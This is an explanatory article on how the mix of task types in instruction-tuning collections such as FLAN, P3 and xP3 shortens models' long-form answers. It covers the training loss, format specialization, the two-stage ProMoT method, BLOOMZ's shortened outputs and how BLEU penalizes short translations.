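# How the mix of task types in an instruction-tuning collection affects long-form writing

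## Instruction collections, task types and long-form writing

Instruction tuning is the stage of training that teaches a language model to answer requests. It starts from a base model, which developers have trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. A base model continues the text it is given and does not reliably follow instructions in it. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give an example in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. When they asked OpenAI's base model GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, it returned three more writing prompts.

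Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, continues a language model's training on pairs of requests and desired answers. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) used the term in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* for training on many datasets at once, each phrased as an instruction. An instruction collection is a set of these request-answer pairs. Its requests fall into task types according to the kind of answer they require, such as a class label, a short answer to a question, a summary or a story. The task mix is the share of each type in the collection.

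The first large public instruction collections came from academic datasets, where most answers are a label or a short phrase. Models trained on them often wrote little when asked for long-form generation, meaning an answer of several paragraphs or more, such as an essay or a story. The task mix is a plausible cause, and the training procedure could explain how it has this effect.

### How each answer teaches a decision to stop

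Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, write out the quantity that instruction tuning makes as small as possible. In slightly simplified notation it is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{j} m_j \, \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$$

Here $t_j$ is the $j$-th token of the request followed by the answer, and $p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j})$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to that token after all the earlier ones. The factor $m_j$ is 1 for answer tokens and 0 for request tokens, so the model is trained to predict only the answer, given the request. Every training answer ends with an end-of-sequence token, which counts as part of the answer. Generation stops when the trained model produces that token.

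Take a collection with two lines in it:

- "Is this review positive or negative? Dull from start to finish." The answer is *negative*, then the end-of-sequence token.
- "Write a story about a frog." The answer is 400 tokens of story, then the end-of-sequence token.

If *negative* is a single token, the first line adds two terms to the sum, one for choosing the right word and one for stopping immediately after it. The second line adds 401 terms, 400 for the tokens of the story and one for stopping at the end. At each of the 400 story positions, training raises the probability of the story token. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, this lowers the probability of the others, including the probability of stopping there. Each answer therefore gives one example of stopping, whatever its length, and a long answer also gives hundreds of examples of continuing.

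This is why it matters how one counts a task mix. Suppose a collection holds 99 reviews like the first line and one story. The story is 1% of the examples but 401 of the 599 terms in the loss, about two thirds. However, 99 of the 100 decisions to stop come after a single token.

This doesn't prove that the model will cut its stories short, because where it stops depends on the request. A model could in principle learn to stop after one word when asked for a classification and to keep writing when asked for a story. Experiments are needed to tell whether training on short answers for one type of task also shortens answers for another.

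### Three collections built from academic datasets

Experiments on this question repeatedly use the same three collections. Each consists of datasets that researchers had built for other purposes, rephrased as requests.

FLAN is the oldest of the three. Wei and colleagues built it from existing datasets because writing many tasks from scratch would have taken too many resources. They sorted 62 public text datasets into 12 clusters by task type, such as sentiment analysis, translation, summarization and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are sentences with gaps for the contents of an example. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, so that a sentiment dataset could also yield requests to write a movie review. They capped the sampling weight at 3,000 examples per dataset, so all datasets above that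 size count equally, and the mix depends largely on the number of datasets of each type. FLAN is also the name of the model they trained on this collection. A later release, *The Flan Collection* (2023), merged the most popular public collections of the time with new templates, and "FLAN V2" in other papers refers to this larger set.

P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, came from an open call to researchers. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) report that 36 contributors had written 2,073 prompts for 177 English datasets. In the tool they used, which *PromptSource* (2022) documents, a prompt is a function that turns one dataset example into a plain-language request and its target answer. For an inference dataset, the request might be "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the stored label 0, 1 or 2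 becomes "yes", "maybe" or "no". Sanh and colleagues trained a model called T0 on part of P3.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these collections by number of tasks, with 1,616 tasks of 76 types from 88 contributors and about five million examples. Each task has a written definition, averaging 57 words, and examples of right and wrong answers. Contributors drew on existing datasets, on by-products of crowdsourcing (ratings of question quality, for instance) and on small synthetic puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string.

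A classification item from this collection looks quite different from the writing requests that users sent to OpenAI. The essay request below paraphrases a sample prompt that Ouyang and colleagues wrote to resemble real ones.

| | Classification item | Essay request |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Say whether the second sentence is the cause or the effect of the first: "The women met for coffee. They wanted to catch up with each other." | A description of some research, then an instruction to write a high school essay on its topics |
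| Good answer | "cause" | Any of countless different essays |
| Length | One word | Several paragraphs |
| How to score it | Compare two strings | Someone has to read it |

The last row explains much about the first collections. Many academic datasets existed for tasks where a program can check the answer, so instruction collections assembled from them were weighted towards such tasks. The tests were too. Sanh and colleagues report accuracy on all their held-out datasets, and where a task offers several options, they take the one T0 gives the highest probability instead of having it write an answer. A model could lose most of its ability to write and still do well on such a test. Of the 12 categories that Wang, Mishra and colleagues set aside for testing, six require an exact match with a label or word. The other six include title generation, keyword tagging and grammar correction, and none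 requires an essay.

Sanh and colleagues cut every training answer at 256 tokens, about 200 words, and Wei and colleagues set the same limit. The limit applied even to the P3 prompts that ask for a whole document given its summary, which seem like good practice for long-form writing.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues list the skew towards short responses among the limitations of their collection, and suggest that it may reflect the tasks available in the field. Three years later, Yizhong Wang, the collection's co-first author, repeated the point in *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025). He added that people who write new instruction data by hand also tend to produce popular language-processing tasks, so paying for more human effort does not by itself correct the mix of tasks.

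### The first statement of the problem

Ouyang and colleagues measured the mismatch in a March 2022 paper that introduced InstructGPT, OpenAI's first widely known instruction-following model. They first trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with answers written by contractors. Then they applied reinforcement learning from human feedback: contractors ranked alternative outputs, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings and trained the language model further to produce outputs with a high predicted rank.

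For comparison, OpenAI trained two copies of the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, one on FLAN and one on T0's data, with roughly a million examples each. It kept the checkpoint of each that its reward model scored highest, which gave both copies a reasonable chance of doing well. For FLAN, that score stopped improving after some 400,000 examples, so more of the same data would probably not have helped. Contractors then compared outputs on prompts that customers had sent to OpenAI. They preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN copy 78% of the time and to the T0 copy 79% of the time (both ±4 points). Both copies did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt.

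Ouyang and colleagues offer two reasons for the gap. Public datasets favour tasks that are easy to score automatically, and they lack variety in their inputs. In support of the first they give the shares of each kind of request among their customers' prompts, as contractors labelled them:

| Kind of request | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Generation | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
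| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarization | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Other | 3.5% |
| Question answering from a given text | 2.6% |
| Extraction | 1.9% |

Classification and both kinds of question answering come to about 18%, generation and brainstorming to about 57%.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because InstructGPT was trained with reinforcement learning and the two copies were not. A fairer baseline is the version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues trained on the contractors' answers alone. The FLAN copy won only 29.8% of comparisons against that version, and the T0 copy 26.8%, so the data made a difference even without reinforcement learning.

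It is harder to say which property of the data made the difference. The contractors' answers were mostly short, averaging 38 tokens for prompts they wrote themselves (median 18) and 88 for prompts from customers (median 39). A model trained mostly on answers of a sentence or two still beat the FLAN copy on customers' requests, which suggests that average answer length is not the whole explanation. The range of requests may matter more, or the minority of long answers may, since the longest demonstrations ran to about 2,000 tokens. A preference vote also does not show whether the FLAN copy lost because it wrote too little or because what it wrote was poor.

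The test prompts also came from the same source as InstructGPT's training prompts. The result reversed on test tasks from a different source. Wang, Mishra and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter model, Tk-Instruct, on their own collection and tested it on 119 English tasks that it had not seen. It scored 62.0 against InstructGPT's 52.1, with a sixteenth of the parameters. T0 scored only 32.3 despite its training on academic tasks, and the researchers suspect that their long task definitions were too unlike the prompts in T0's training data. In both comparisons, the winning model was tested on requests that resembled its own training data.

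Requests have changed since 2022. *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary from the United Nations University, puts practical guidance first at about 29% of ChatGPT conversations. Writing fell from 36% to 24%, and seeking information rose from 14% to 24%. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2022, because the categories differ and the older figures describe users trying out OpenAI's models in a developers' web interface, while the newer ones describe the general public. Still, requests that resemble question answering probably make up a larger share now, and much of what counts as writing is editing messages rather than composing from scratch. Writing is more common at work, where it makes up 40% of messages in the same summary. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people at work are more than twice as likely as people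 outside it to have ChatGPT complete a task or create something. OpenAI's data for September 2026 also show that writing and technical help come up more often in work contexts, and because the data leave out enterprise accounts, they probably understate business use. A collection made up mainly of labels and short phrases would still miss much of what people ask for, but requests for long essays are not typical either.

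### Scoring a long answer

The Tk-Instruct comparison uses ROUGE-L, which, like BLEU and METEOR, measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text. For one-word answers, this is close to accuracy. But two good essays on the same topic may share few words beyond the common ones, and a model can score well on a rewriting task by copying its input.

To evaluate answers to open-ended requests, many researchers now use a model judge, a language model that grades an answer or picks the better of two. Wang, Ivison and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge and found that a model's win rate correlated strongly with the average number of unique tokens in its answers. Such a judge may penalise an answer for being short, even when the request did not need a longer one.

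### Five explanations to tell apart

If a model trained on an academic collection returns two sentences when someone asks for an essay, the failure has at least five possible causes, and more than one may apply.

The model may have lost the ability to write, because training on labels changes the same parameters that produced fluent paragraphs in the base model and could overwrite them. Wei and colleagues saw a related loss in models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, where instruction tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks. In their largest models, instruction tuning raised those scores, and raised them more as they added task types. They suggest that the roughly 40 training tasks had filled the small models' capacity. The unseen tasks had short answers, so the finding applies to essays only by analogy.

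The model may instead still be able to write at length but have learned to stop early, as we would expect from the loss function. To distinguish this from a lost ability, one can block the end-of-sequence token and read what the model writes next. Good paragraphs would suggest a habit of stopping early, which should be much easier to undo than a lost skill. Repetition or nonsense would suggest real damage, but not conclusively, because a base model forced to continue can also ramble.

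Low-quality data would also produce a similar symptom. When a template turns a sentiment dataset into requests for movie reviews, the training answers are the reviews already in the dataset, which nobody wrote as good replies to those requests. If low-quality data is the cause, better-written answers should help even if the mix of task types stays the same.

A weak base model may have been unable to write good essays even before instruction tuning. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained several base models of about 7 billion parameters on the same data mixture and had GPT-4 compare their outputs with those of an older OpenAI model. Pythia, which was pretrained on 300 billion tokens, won 23.5% of the comparisons, while LLaMA-2, which was pretrained on 2 trillion, won 57.3%. A study that compares two instruction collections on two different base models can therefore mistake a difference between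 the base models for an effect of the task mix. Ouyang and colleagues avoided this problem by using GPT-3 throughout.

Finally, biased scoring can make a model seem worse at long-form writing than it is, or hide a real weakness. A judge that favors long answers will underrate a model that gives short, good ones, and reporting answer length alongside quality scores helps reveal this bias. A multiple-choice benchmark can give full marks to a model that can no longer write a paragraph, and the only way to detect that is to have the model write something long and read it.

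## Fine-tuning on a single classification task

Training a model only on short answers is the simplest way to find out how they affect it. In *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) trained mT5 XXL, a multilingual base model with 13 billion parameters, on Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE). RTE is a natural language inference dataset of about 2,500 sentence pairs, and the answer for each pair is "True" or "False".

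During fine-tuning, mT5 was also tested on other tasks, with one worked example in each prompt to show what kind of answer was wanted. After 300 training steps, or nearly eight passes through the dataset, 90% of its answers to trivia questions were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, so were more than 99% of its answers to prompts asking for a translation from English into German. When asked for a one-sentence summary of a report on the Italian Grand Prix, the tuned model answered "True", while the original mT5 gave a summary that wrongly said Hamilton had won the British Grand Prix.

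Scores on six of the eight test tasks fell to about zero. The other two tasks, CB and WiC, are also classification tasks with true/false answers, and accuracy on CB rose from 46% to 73%. Because of that gain, the average over all eight tasks fell only from 17.5 to 15.4, even though the model could no longer do most of them.

### Why the model learns the format first

Wang, Si and colleagues call this format specialization. They use "format" to mean whatever the answers in a dataset have in common, such as their length, language, punctuation and style. Every answer in RTE is one of two words, so every training example pushes the model towards those words, whatever the input.

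A rough calculation shows how strong this push can be. If the model gives the correct label a probability of one in a thousand before training, its loss on that label is −ln 0.001, or about 6.9. If it then learns to give "True" and "False" a probability of one half each, without using the sentences, the loss falls to −ln 0.5, or about 0.7. About nine tenths of the possible improvement therefore comes from learning the format, and the rest requires telling one sentence pair from another.

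To check that mT5 learned in this order, the researchers randomly shuffled the labels in a copy of RTE, so the answers kept the right format but no longer depended on the sentences. They then compared the two versions' gradients, the directions in which a training step moves the parameters. At the start of training the gradients were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity near 1, so the first step would have been much the same with shuffled labels. After 400 steps the similarity was about 0.2. By then almost all the model's outputs were "True" or "False", and the model still had to learn which of the two to choose.

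A second dataset supports the idea that the format matters, rather than a general conflict between classifying and writing. When the researchers trained mT5 on OpenbookQA, where the answer is a letter from A to D, it scored zero even on CB and WiC, which are also classification tasks but don't use letters as labels.

### Putting the format into a removable prompt

If the format is the first thing a model learns, one can try to store it somewhere other than in the model. The method that Wang, Si and colleagues propose, ProMoT (short for "Prompt Tuning with Model Tuning"), has two training stages:

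1. Freeze the model and put 100 trainable vectors in front of the input. These vectors take the place of word embeddings but don't correspond to any words, and researchers call them a soft prompt. Train only the soft prompt on the task, so that it learns to make the frozen model answer "True" or "False".
2. Freeze the soft prompt and train the model itself, with the prompt still attached. Since the prompt already produces the right format, the gradient no longer has to push the model's own parameters towards it.

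Afterwards, one keeps the soft prompt for requests in the trained format and removes it for everything else. The table shows scores after RTE training, with one worked example in each test prompt. Trivia and web questions are scored by exact match, translation by BLEU, and summaries by ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs.

| Test task | Original mT5 | Ordinary training | Two-stage training |
|---|---|---|---|
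| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 17.6 | 0.2 | 17.6 |
| Web questions | 9.7 | 0.1 | 11.1 |
| English–German translation | 4.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| News summaries (XSum) | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| How-to summaries (WikiLingua) | 4.6 | 0.0 | 4.8 |

The two-stage model also scored slightly higher on RTE itself, at 92.8% against 92.1% for ordinary training. The stages had to run in sequence, because the model again scored zero on translation and summarization when the researchers trained the soft prompt and the model at the same time.

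A parallel experiment, in which the researchers trained on English–French translation, suggests that the second stage does teach the model something. With the soft prompt removed, the two-stage model scored 15.5 on English–German translation, up from 4.0 for the original mT5. After ordinary training on the same data, the model scored 0.7, and in the sample outputs it answered in French when asked for German. On RTE, however, the second stage may preserve the model simply because it has little left to teach it. The soft prompt alone already reached 91.3%, so it must have absorbed much more than the format, and the researchers acknowledge that nothing guarantees a clean division.

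A model can therefore learn a true/false task without losing its other skills. The two-stage method prevents the damage but does not reverse it, so its success doesn't show that the model that answered "True" to everything still had those skills. The original mT5 also wrote poorly, and none of the tests required more than a few sentences.

### Classification to generation, and the reverse

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, ran a broader version of the experiment on Llama-2-7B, which generates text the same way GPT-3 does. Two of their five tasks require writing, either a summary of a news article or a question that fits a given answer. The other three are sentiment classification, paraphrase detection and natural language inference. To compare tasks, they trained a separate copy of the model on 2,000 examples of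 each task and tested each copy on the other tasks, with worked examples in the prompt when the test required writing.

The copies trained on classification scored almost zero ROUGE-L on both writing tasks. The researchers read the outputs and found mostly class labels. Training on a writing task usually did little harm to classification and sometimes improved it. For example, the copy trained on news summaries did much better at natural language inference than the original model.

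The wording of the prompt was part of the explanation. Every training prompt had started with the same "###" marker, whatever the task, and the model may have learned to output a label whenever it saw the marker. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with differently worded prompts, without retraining, and the copy trained on sentiment classification began to write summaries again. Because only the prompt changed, this is the most direct evidence here that a model can keep the ability to write while it outputs only labels. However, the same copy still failed at writing questions.

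In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) repeated the cross-task test with most of the same datasets and two other models. After classification training, scores on writing tasks fell by an average of 61.4% for OLMo-1B and 61.0% for Llama3-8B. They trained Llama3-8B with a learning rate 400 times lower than the one Yang and colleagues used, so the effect does not depend on an unusually high learning rate. After training on writing tasks, OLMo-1B's classification scores did not change significantly.

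The asymmetry between the two directions is probably smaller than it looks. Both studies scored classification from label probabilities, as Sanh and colleagues did with T0, so a model that would have answered "Are they paraphrasing?" with a paragraph was not penalized. Sun and Dredze found that the untuned OLMo-1B scored zero on one paraphrase dataset when it had to write the label, and 56% when they took the answer from the label probabilities. The models had no such help on the writing tasks, where they had to produce the text.

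Both studies also capped generated answers at 60 tokens, or roughly 45 words. That is long enough to see that a model writes "negative" in place of a summary, but too short to test essay writing.

### How much shorter the answers get

Work from 2026 measures length directly. It further trains instruction-tuned models on short answers to questions instead of class labels.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 2,500 examples from each of three question-answering datasets. On NQ-Open, one of the three, the average answer fell from 11.9 tokens to about 5.3 when they trained a small set of added parameters, and to 4.4 when they trained the whole model. The standard deviation of answer length also fell, from 5.0 to about 1.8. Putting ten short worked examples in the prompt, with no training, only reduced the average to 10.9 tokens and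 made the lengths more variable. The test questions were of the same kind as the training data, for which a short phrase is the right answer, so the results show how closely a model picks up the length of its training answers but not whether it carries that length over to other requests.

Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, did test other requests. They took three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained each on 9,600 questions about new facts, in two separate subject areas. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens. Before this training, the same models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. A single pass through the data was enough to shorten their answers to quite different requests:

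| Test | Median length before | Median length after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions with checkable constraints (IFEval) | 190 words | 20 words | −44.9 |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 242 words | 42 words | −28.0 |
| Reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 122 words | 54 words | −36.0 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 46 words | 23 words | −30.5 |
| Multiple choice (MMLU) | – | – | −0.4 |

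One prompt was a request for a letter to a friend, all in lowercase, urging them to vote. Before fine-tuning, one model wrote a 155-word letter. Afterwards it wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." The failure that users of early instruction-tuned models saw was much more like this than like the label "True". The answer is sensible and on topic, but it stops where a letter would have continued. Accuracy hardly changed on MMLU, where the researchers only compared the probabilities of the given options.

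Across 60 trained models, Shi and colleagues found that those whose answers shrank most tended to lose the most accuracy. But shorter answers do not seem to explain the whole loss. The pass rate fell by only 11 points on constraints about length, compared with 55 or more on constraints about structure or specific content, and answers much longer than the original model's also failed more often. Shorter answers can even come with higher scores. *How code helps different tasks?* (2026) compares 60 models, trained from six base models on ten categories of data. All 60 gave shorter answers than their base model to a set of school mathematics problems, but scores rose for three of the base models and fell for the other three.

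Training on short answers does not always shorten a model's output. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) tried to make Phi-3-mini, a wordy small model, more concise by training it on human-written answers from two question-answering datasets. The ratio of the model's answer length to the human answer length rose by about a quarter. The paper suggests that the training may have been too slight to change how the model writes, or may have disrupted how it determines when to stop.

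### From one task to hundreds

Unlike all of this training data, a collection such as FLAN or P3 has no single format that fits all its answers. A model that always outputs "True" would do badly on most of the collection, so training pushes it to infer from the request what kind of answer to give.

Fine-tuning on even two tasks instead of one can preserve more of a model's other abilities. Wang, Si and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to train mT5 on a mixture of RTE and English–French translation. Training on either task alone had cut its trivia score from 17.6 to below 0.2, but training on both cut it only to 15.8. The mixture was much less effective at preserving other kinds of writing. Summaries of news articles scored 0.4, against 6.4 for the original model, and English–German translation scored 0.9, against 4.0. Learning to switch between two formats helped the model with short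 factual answers, which resemble neither format exactly, but not with summaries.

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained base models on single tasks with longer and more varied answers than classification, such as writing poems from their titles. A Llama-2-7B trained only on poems still gave ordinary answers to most other requests, and used the trained style only when a request resembled its training data. A model judge preferred its answers to those of a fully instruction-tuned copy 22.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for the base model without fine-tuning. Training on recipes, mathematics problems or code had a similar effect, but training on chess games did not help. Training on a single task therefore does not seem enough to explain why a model would answer every request with "True" or "False". Having only two possible answers,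 each one word long, probably contributes.

The shortening that Shi and colleagues measured is harder to dismiss, because their 9,600 answers were all different and the effect still spread to letters and mathematics. They largely prevented it by changing the mix. They had each model answer 9,600 general instructions, then trained it on equal numbers of these answers and the new facts. With ordinary training on both sets, scores on the five tests fell by an average of 3.1 points, compared with 28.1 for the facts alone. The answers that came with the instructions also protected the models, but less well than the models' own, with an average drop of 7.5 points.

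An academic collection has varied requests but few long answers. Training on a hundred classification tasks, each with its own labels, would stop a model from repeating one label, since it would have to find the right labels in each request. Each task would still teach it to stop after a word or two. Varied instructions may limit the damage if they help the model associate brevity with particular requests, especially when the prompt states the answer format. But the short answers of BLOOMZ, a multilingual model trained on a descendant of P3, suggest that a model can follow many different instructions and still be brief when it should not be.

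## BLOOMZ, a model trained mostly on single-sentence answers

BLOOM is a base model with 176 billion parameters from BigScience, an open research project. Its training text covered 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. In *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, Sutawika, Biderman and colleagues (2022) instruction-tuned BLOOM and called the result BLOOMZ. They mainly wanted to know whether instruction tuning in English also helps a model in other languages, and found that it does. They also noticed that BLOOMZ wrote too little on tasks that needed long answers, and tried several remedies on a smaller version of it.

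To train BLOOMZ, the researchers extended P3 into a multilingual collection called xP3. They added 30 datasets and four groups of tasks that P3 lacked: translation, simplification, writing programs, and miscellaneous code tasks such as naming a function. All the requests are in English, even when the text they refer to is in another language. Answer formats vary across tasks, but most answers are one sentence long. For comparison, the researchers also trained BLOOMZ-P3 from the same base model, using only the English P3.

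### Understanding scores rise while generation scores fall

Sutawika and colleagues tracked two groups of validation tasks during training. Accuracy on language-understanding tasks kept rising, while BLEU scores on translation and summarization jumped at the start and then declined. The jump probably came from the model learning to do what the request asks. The researchers attribute the decline to the short answers in xP3.

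The two curves plot different measures, which exaggerates the contrast between them. For multiple-choice tasks the researchers compared option probabilities, as with T0, so stopping early more often could not lower the score. BLEU penalizes any output shorter than the reference. The curves would therefore move apart even if BLOOMZ translated each sentence as well as before but translated fewer sentences.

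The researchers used the validation scores to decide when to stop training the full-size BLOOMZ. They stopped after about 2.1 billion tokens, although they had trained other versions for 13 billion. The problem is therefore milder in the published model than at the far end of the curves.

### Shorter programs

HumanEval gives a model the start of a Python function with a description of what it should do, then runs tests on the completed function. According to the paper's appendix, BLOOM's solutions averaged 247 characters and BLOOMZ's averaged 144, or about 42% fewer. The 70% reduction given in the main text is incorrect, because 70% is about how much longer BLOOM's solutions were than BLOOMZ's. BLOOMZ also wrote almost no comments, averaging 0.04 per solution compared with BLOOM's 0.69.

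Shorter code is not necessarily worse. The task in one problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. BLOOM wrote a loop that takes up several lines, while BLOOMZ wrote a single expression, and the researchers describe both solutions as correct.

More surprisingly, BLOOMZ's programs were much shorter than the ones it had trained on. Code answers in xP3 average 531 characters, more than twice the length of BLOOM's solutions. If BLOOMZ had learned program length from code tasks alone, we would expect its programs to be longer than BLOOM's. This suggests that the short answers to other tasks affected its code too. The evidence is indirect, because the programs in xP3 solve different, and perhaps larger, problems than those in HumanEval.

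The table gives the estimated chance that at least one of 1, 10 or 100 attempts at a problem passes the tests.

| Model | Instruction collection | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | None | 15.52% | 32.20% | 55.45% |
| BLOOMZ | xP3 | 12.06% | 26.53% | 48.44% |
| BLOOMZ-P3 | P3 | 6.13% | 11.79% | 18.73% |

Short answers are one possible reason that BLOOMZ-P3 did much worse than BLOOMZ. Another is that P3 contains no code, so the model may have lost some of its programming skill during instruction tuning.

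BLOOMZ's instruction tuning included code, but its first-attempt success rate still fell by 3.5 points. In smaller models, instruction tuning on xP3 raised the rate, from 7.73% to 8.06% at 7.1 billion parameters and from 0.82% to 2.18% at 560 million. A weak base model may gain more from learning to follow the request than it loses by writing less.

### Giving every answer the same weight

The loss function in the introduction counts all answer tokens equally. For BLOOMZ, the researchers divided the loss on each token by the length of the answer it belongs to:

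$$L_{\text{norm}}(\theta) = -\sum_{i} \frac{1}{n_i} \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \log p_\theta(a_{i,j} \mid x_i, a_{i,<j})$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th request, $a_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th token of its answer, and $n_i$ is the number of tokens in that answer. Each answer now has a total weight of 1, however long it is. The researchers wanted a multiple-choice answer to count as much as a translation.

Take 100 training answers, of which 90 have one token and 10 have 500 tokens.

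| Loss | Weight of the 90 short answers | Weight of the 10 long answers | Share of the short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token counts equally | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% |
| Every answer counts equally | 90 | 10 | 90% |

Both rows use the same data, but the model trains almost entirely on long answers in one and almost entirely on short answers in the other. The task mix therefore depends on the loss function as well as the collection. The rows give shares of the weight, which can differ from shares of the loss because a token that the model already predicts with near certainty adds almost nothing to the loss.

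Normalization has an even larger effect on the decision to stop. Counting the end-of-sequence token, each short answer has two tokens and each long one has 501. With normalization, stopping after the first token carries 45% of the total weight, while continuing at the 5,000 positions inside the long answers carries 10% altogether. Without normalization, the figures are about 2% and 96%.

### Four attempts to lengthen the answers

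To study a severe case of the problem, the researchers trained the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM on xP3 for the full 13 billion tokens. They tested it on translating European Union legal texts between English and French. The reference translations average 1,965 characters, or about 491 tokens. For each direction, they took the median BLEU score of three prompts, then averaged the two directions.

| Version | Training tokens | BLEU | Average output (characters) |
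|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 13 billion | 0.00 | 122 |
| Stop training early | 6 billion | 0.00 | 155 |
| Remove length normalization | 13 billion | 0.06 | 364 |
| Add long tasks | 13 billion | 0.06 | 136 |
| Force at least 768 tokens when generating | 13 billion | 9.05 | 3,072 |

The default model wrote 122 characters, about the length of a sentence and 6% of what the task required.

If training stops early, the model sees fewer short answers. At 6 billion tokens, its output was 27% longer than the default but still far too short.

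Removing the normalization tripled the output, with no change to the data. This was by far the largest effect of any change to training, as we would expect from the worked example. But the change also reduced accuracy on the understanding tasks by 10%, so the researchers kept the normalization in their final models.

The added long tasks, such as writing a whole news article from its title, made up 10% of the training data but lengthened the output by only 11%. One likely reason is that the loss was still normalized. If the 10% refers to examples, the long tasks carried only 10% of the weight in the loss, as in the second row of the worked example. The researchers did not report a run that combined long tasks with an unnormalized loss, which would have tested this explanation. The model may also have learned to write long answers to requests for news articles but not to requests for translation.

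The last change requires no training. The researchers blocked the end-of-sequence token until the output reached 768 tokens, and BLEU rose from 0 to 9.05.

The final models combine early stopping with added long tasks. The researchers also recommend setting a minimum length whenever a user wants a long answer. Someone must therefore know in advance roughly how long the answer should be, because a minimum of 768 tokens would ruin the answer to a multiple-choice question.

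### What a BLEU score of 9 leaves open

At first sight, the table seems to show that changes to the training data are nearly useless and that the model only needed permission to continue. Much of the contrast comes from the way BLEU treats short outputs. When an output of length $c$ is shorter than its reference of length $r$, BLEU multiplies the score by

$$e^{\,1 - r/c}$$

With 122 characters against 1,965, this factor is about 0.0000003, so even a flawless translation of the first sentence would score 0.00. At 364 characters it is about 0.012, so a perfect partial translation could score at most 1.2 out of 100. These limits are approximate, because BLEU counts words and the table gives a single average length for several prompts and both directions. Still, BLEU could hardly have shown an improvement in any of the first four rows. Output length is the better measure for those rows, and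 the loss function affected it a good deal.

The forced outputs were longer than the references, so this penalty no longer applied. Two rough calculations help to interpret the score of 9.05. If a 3,072-character output began with 122 characters of perfect translation and nothing after that matched the reference, about 4% of the text would be correct. The BLEU score would be about 4, or a few points more if common words matched by chance. If the output instead contained the whole correct translation and then ran on to the same length, about 64% of the text would match, for a score of about 64. The actual score is much closer to the first case.

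The experiment therefore shows only that early stopping was enough by itself to produce a score of zero, and that the model could probably translate somewhat more than it did when it was free to stop early. Sutawika and colleagues describe the forced outputs as long generations "of good quality", but a score of 9 does not establish that.

The low score could have several causes. BLOOM may never have been good at translating a whole legal document, and the table doesn't include a score for the base model under the same minimum length. Instruction tuning may have damaged the model's ability to write long text. The minimum also does some harm, since it is over 50% longer than the average reference. The reported average of 3,072 characters is exactly four times the 768-token minimum, and the researchers use the same rate of about four characters per token for the references. This suggests that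 the model padded many of its answers to reach the minimum, then stopped as soon as it could.

*Learning to Decode for Future Success* (2017), which studied an earlier generation of language models, warned that forcing a model to continue can itself lead to poor text. When a model has chosen its words for a short answer, there may be nothing sensible left to add, so an artificially lengthened reply tends to be bad. Translation is less prone to this than conversation because the source text still contains untranslated sentences.

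Learning when to stop may also affect more than the final token. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, summarizes experiments from 2020 in which researchers trained a small language model on nested brackets without an end-of-sequence token. The model could handle sequences up to ten times longer than those it was trained on. The proposed explanation is that the end-of-sequence token leads a model to keep an implicit count of its position and stay within the lengths it has seen. If something similar happens in a large model, blocking the token during generation would leave this count in place.

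A little evidence suggests that BLOOMZ could still write at length without being forced to. When given a moral and asked for a fable, it produced an interesting story with the right moral, although the researchers picked this example from 16 attempts. In a second example, it got the moral wrong.

A minimum length also helps in comparing models, because a judge's preference for long answers has less influence when the answers are similar in length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) blocked the end-of-sequence token until the 150th token in two comparison models, which made their answers about as long as those of a model trained on 1,000 long answers. A similar test for BLOOMZ would set the same minimum for the base model and the tuned model and compare their translations.

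### Averaging over tokens or over answers

Developers still disagree about how much weight a long answer should have. *Jais 3* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred models, averages the loss over all trained tokens, so a conversation counts in proportion to its length. *MusTBench* (2026) trains a model to answer questions about music, using answers that range from single letters to long descriptions. It averages the loss first within each answer and then within each task type, so that the descriptions do not dominate.

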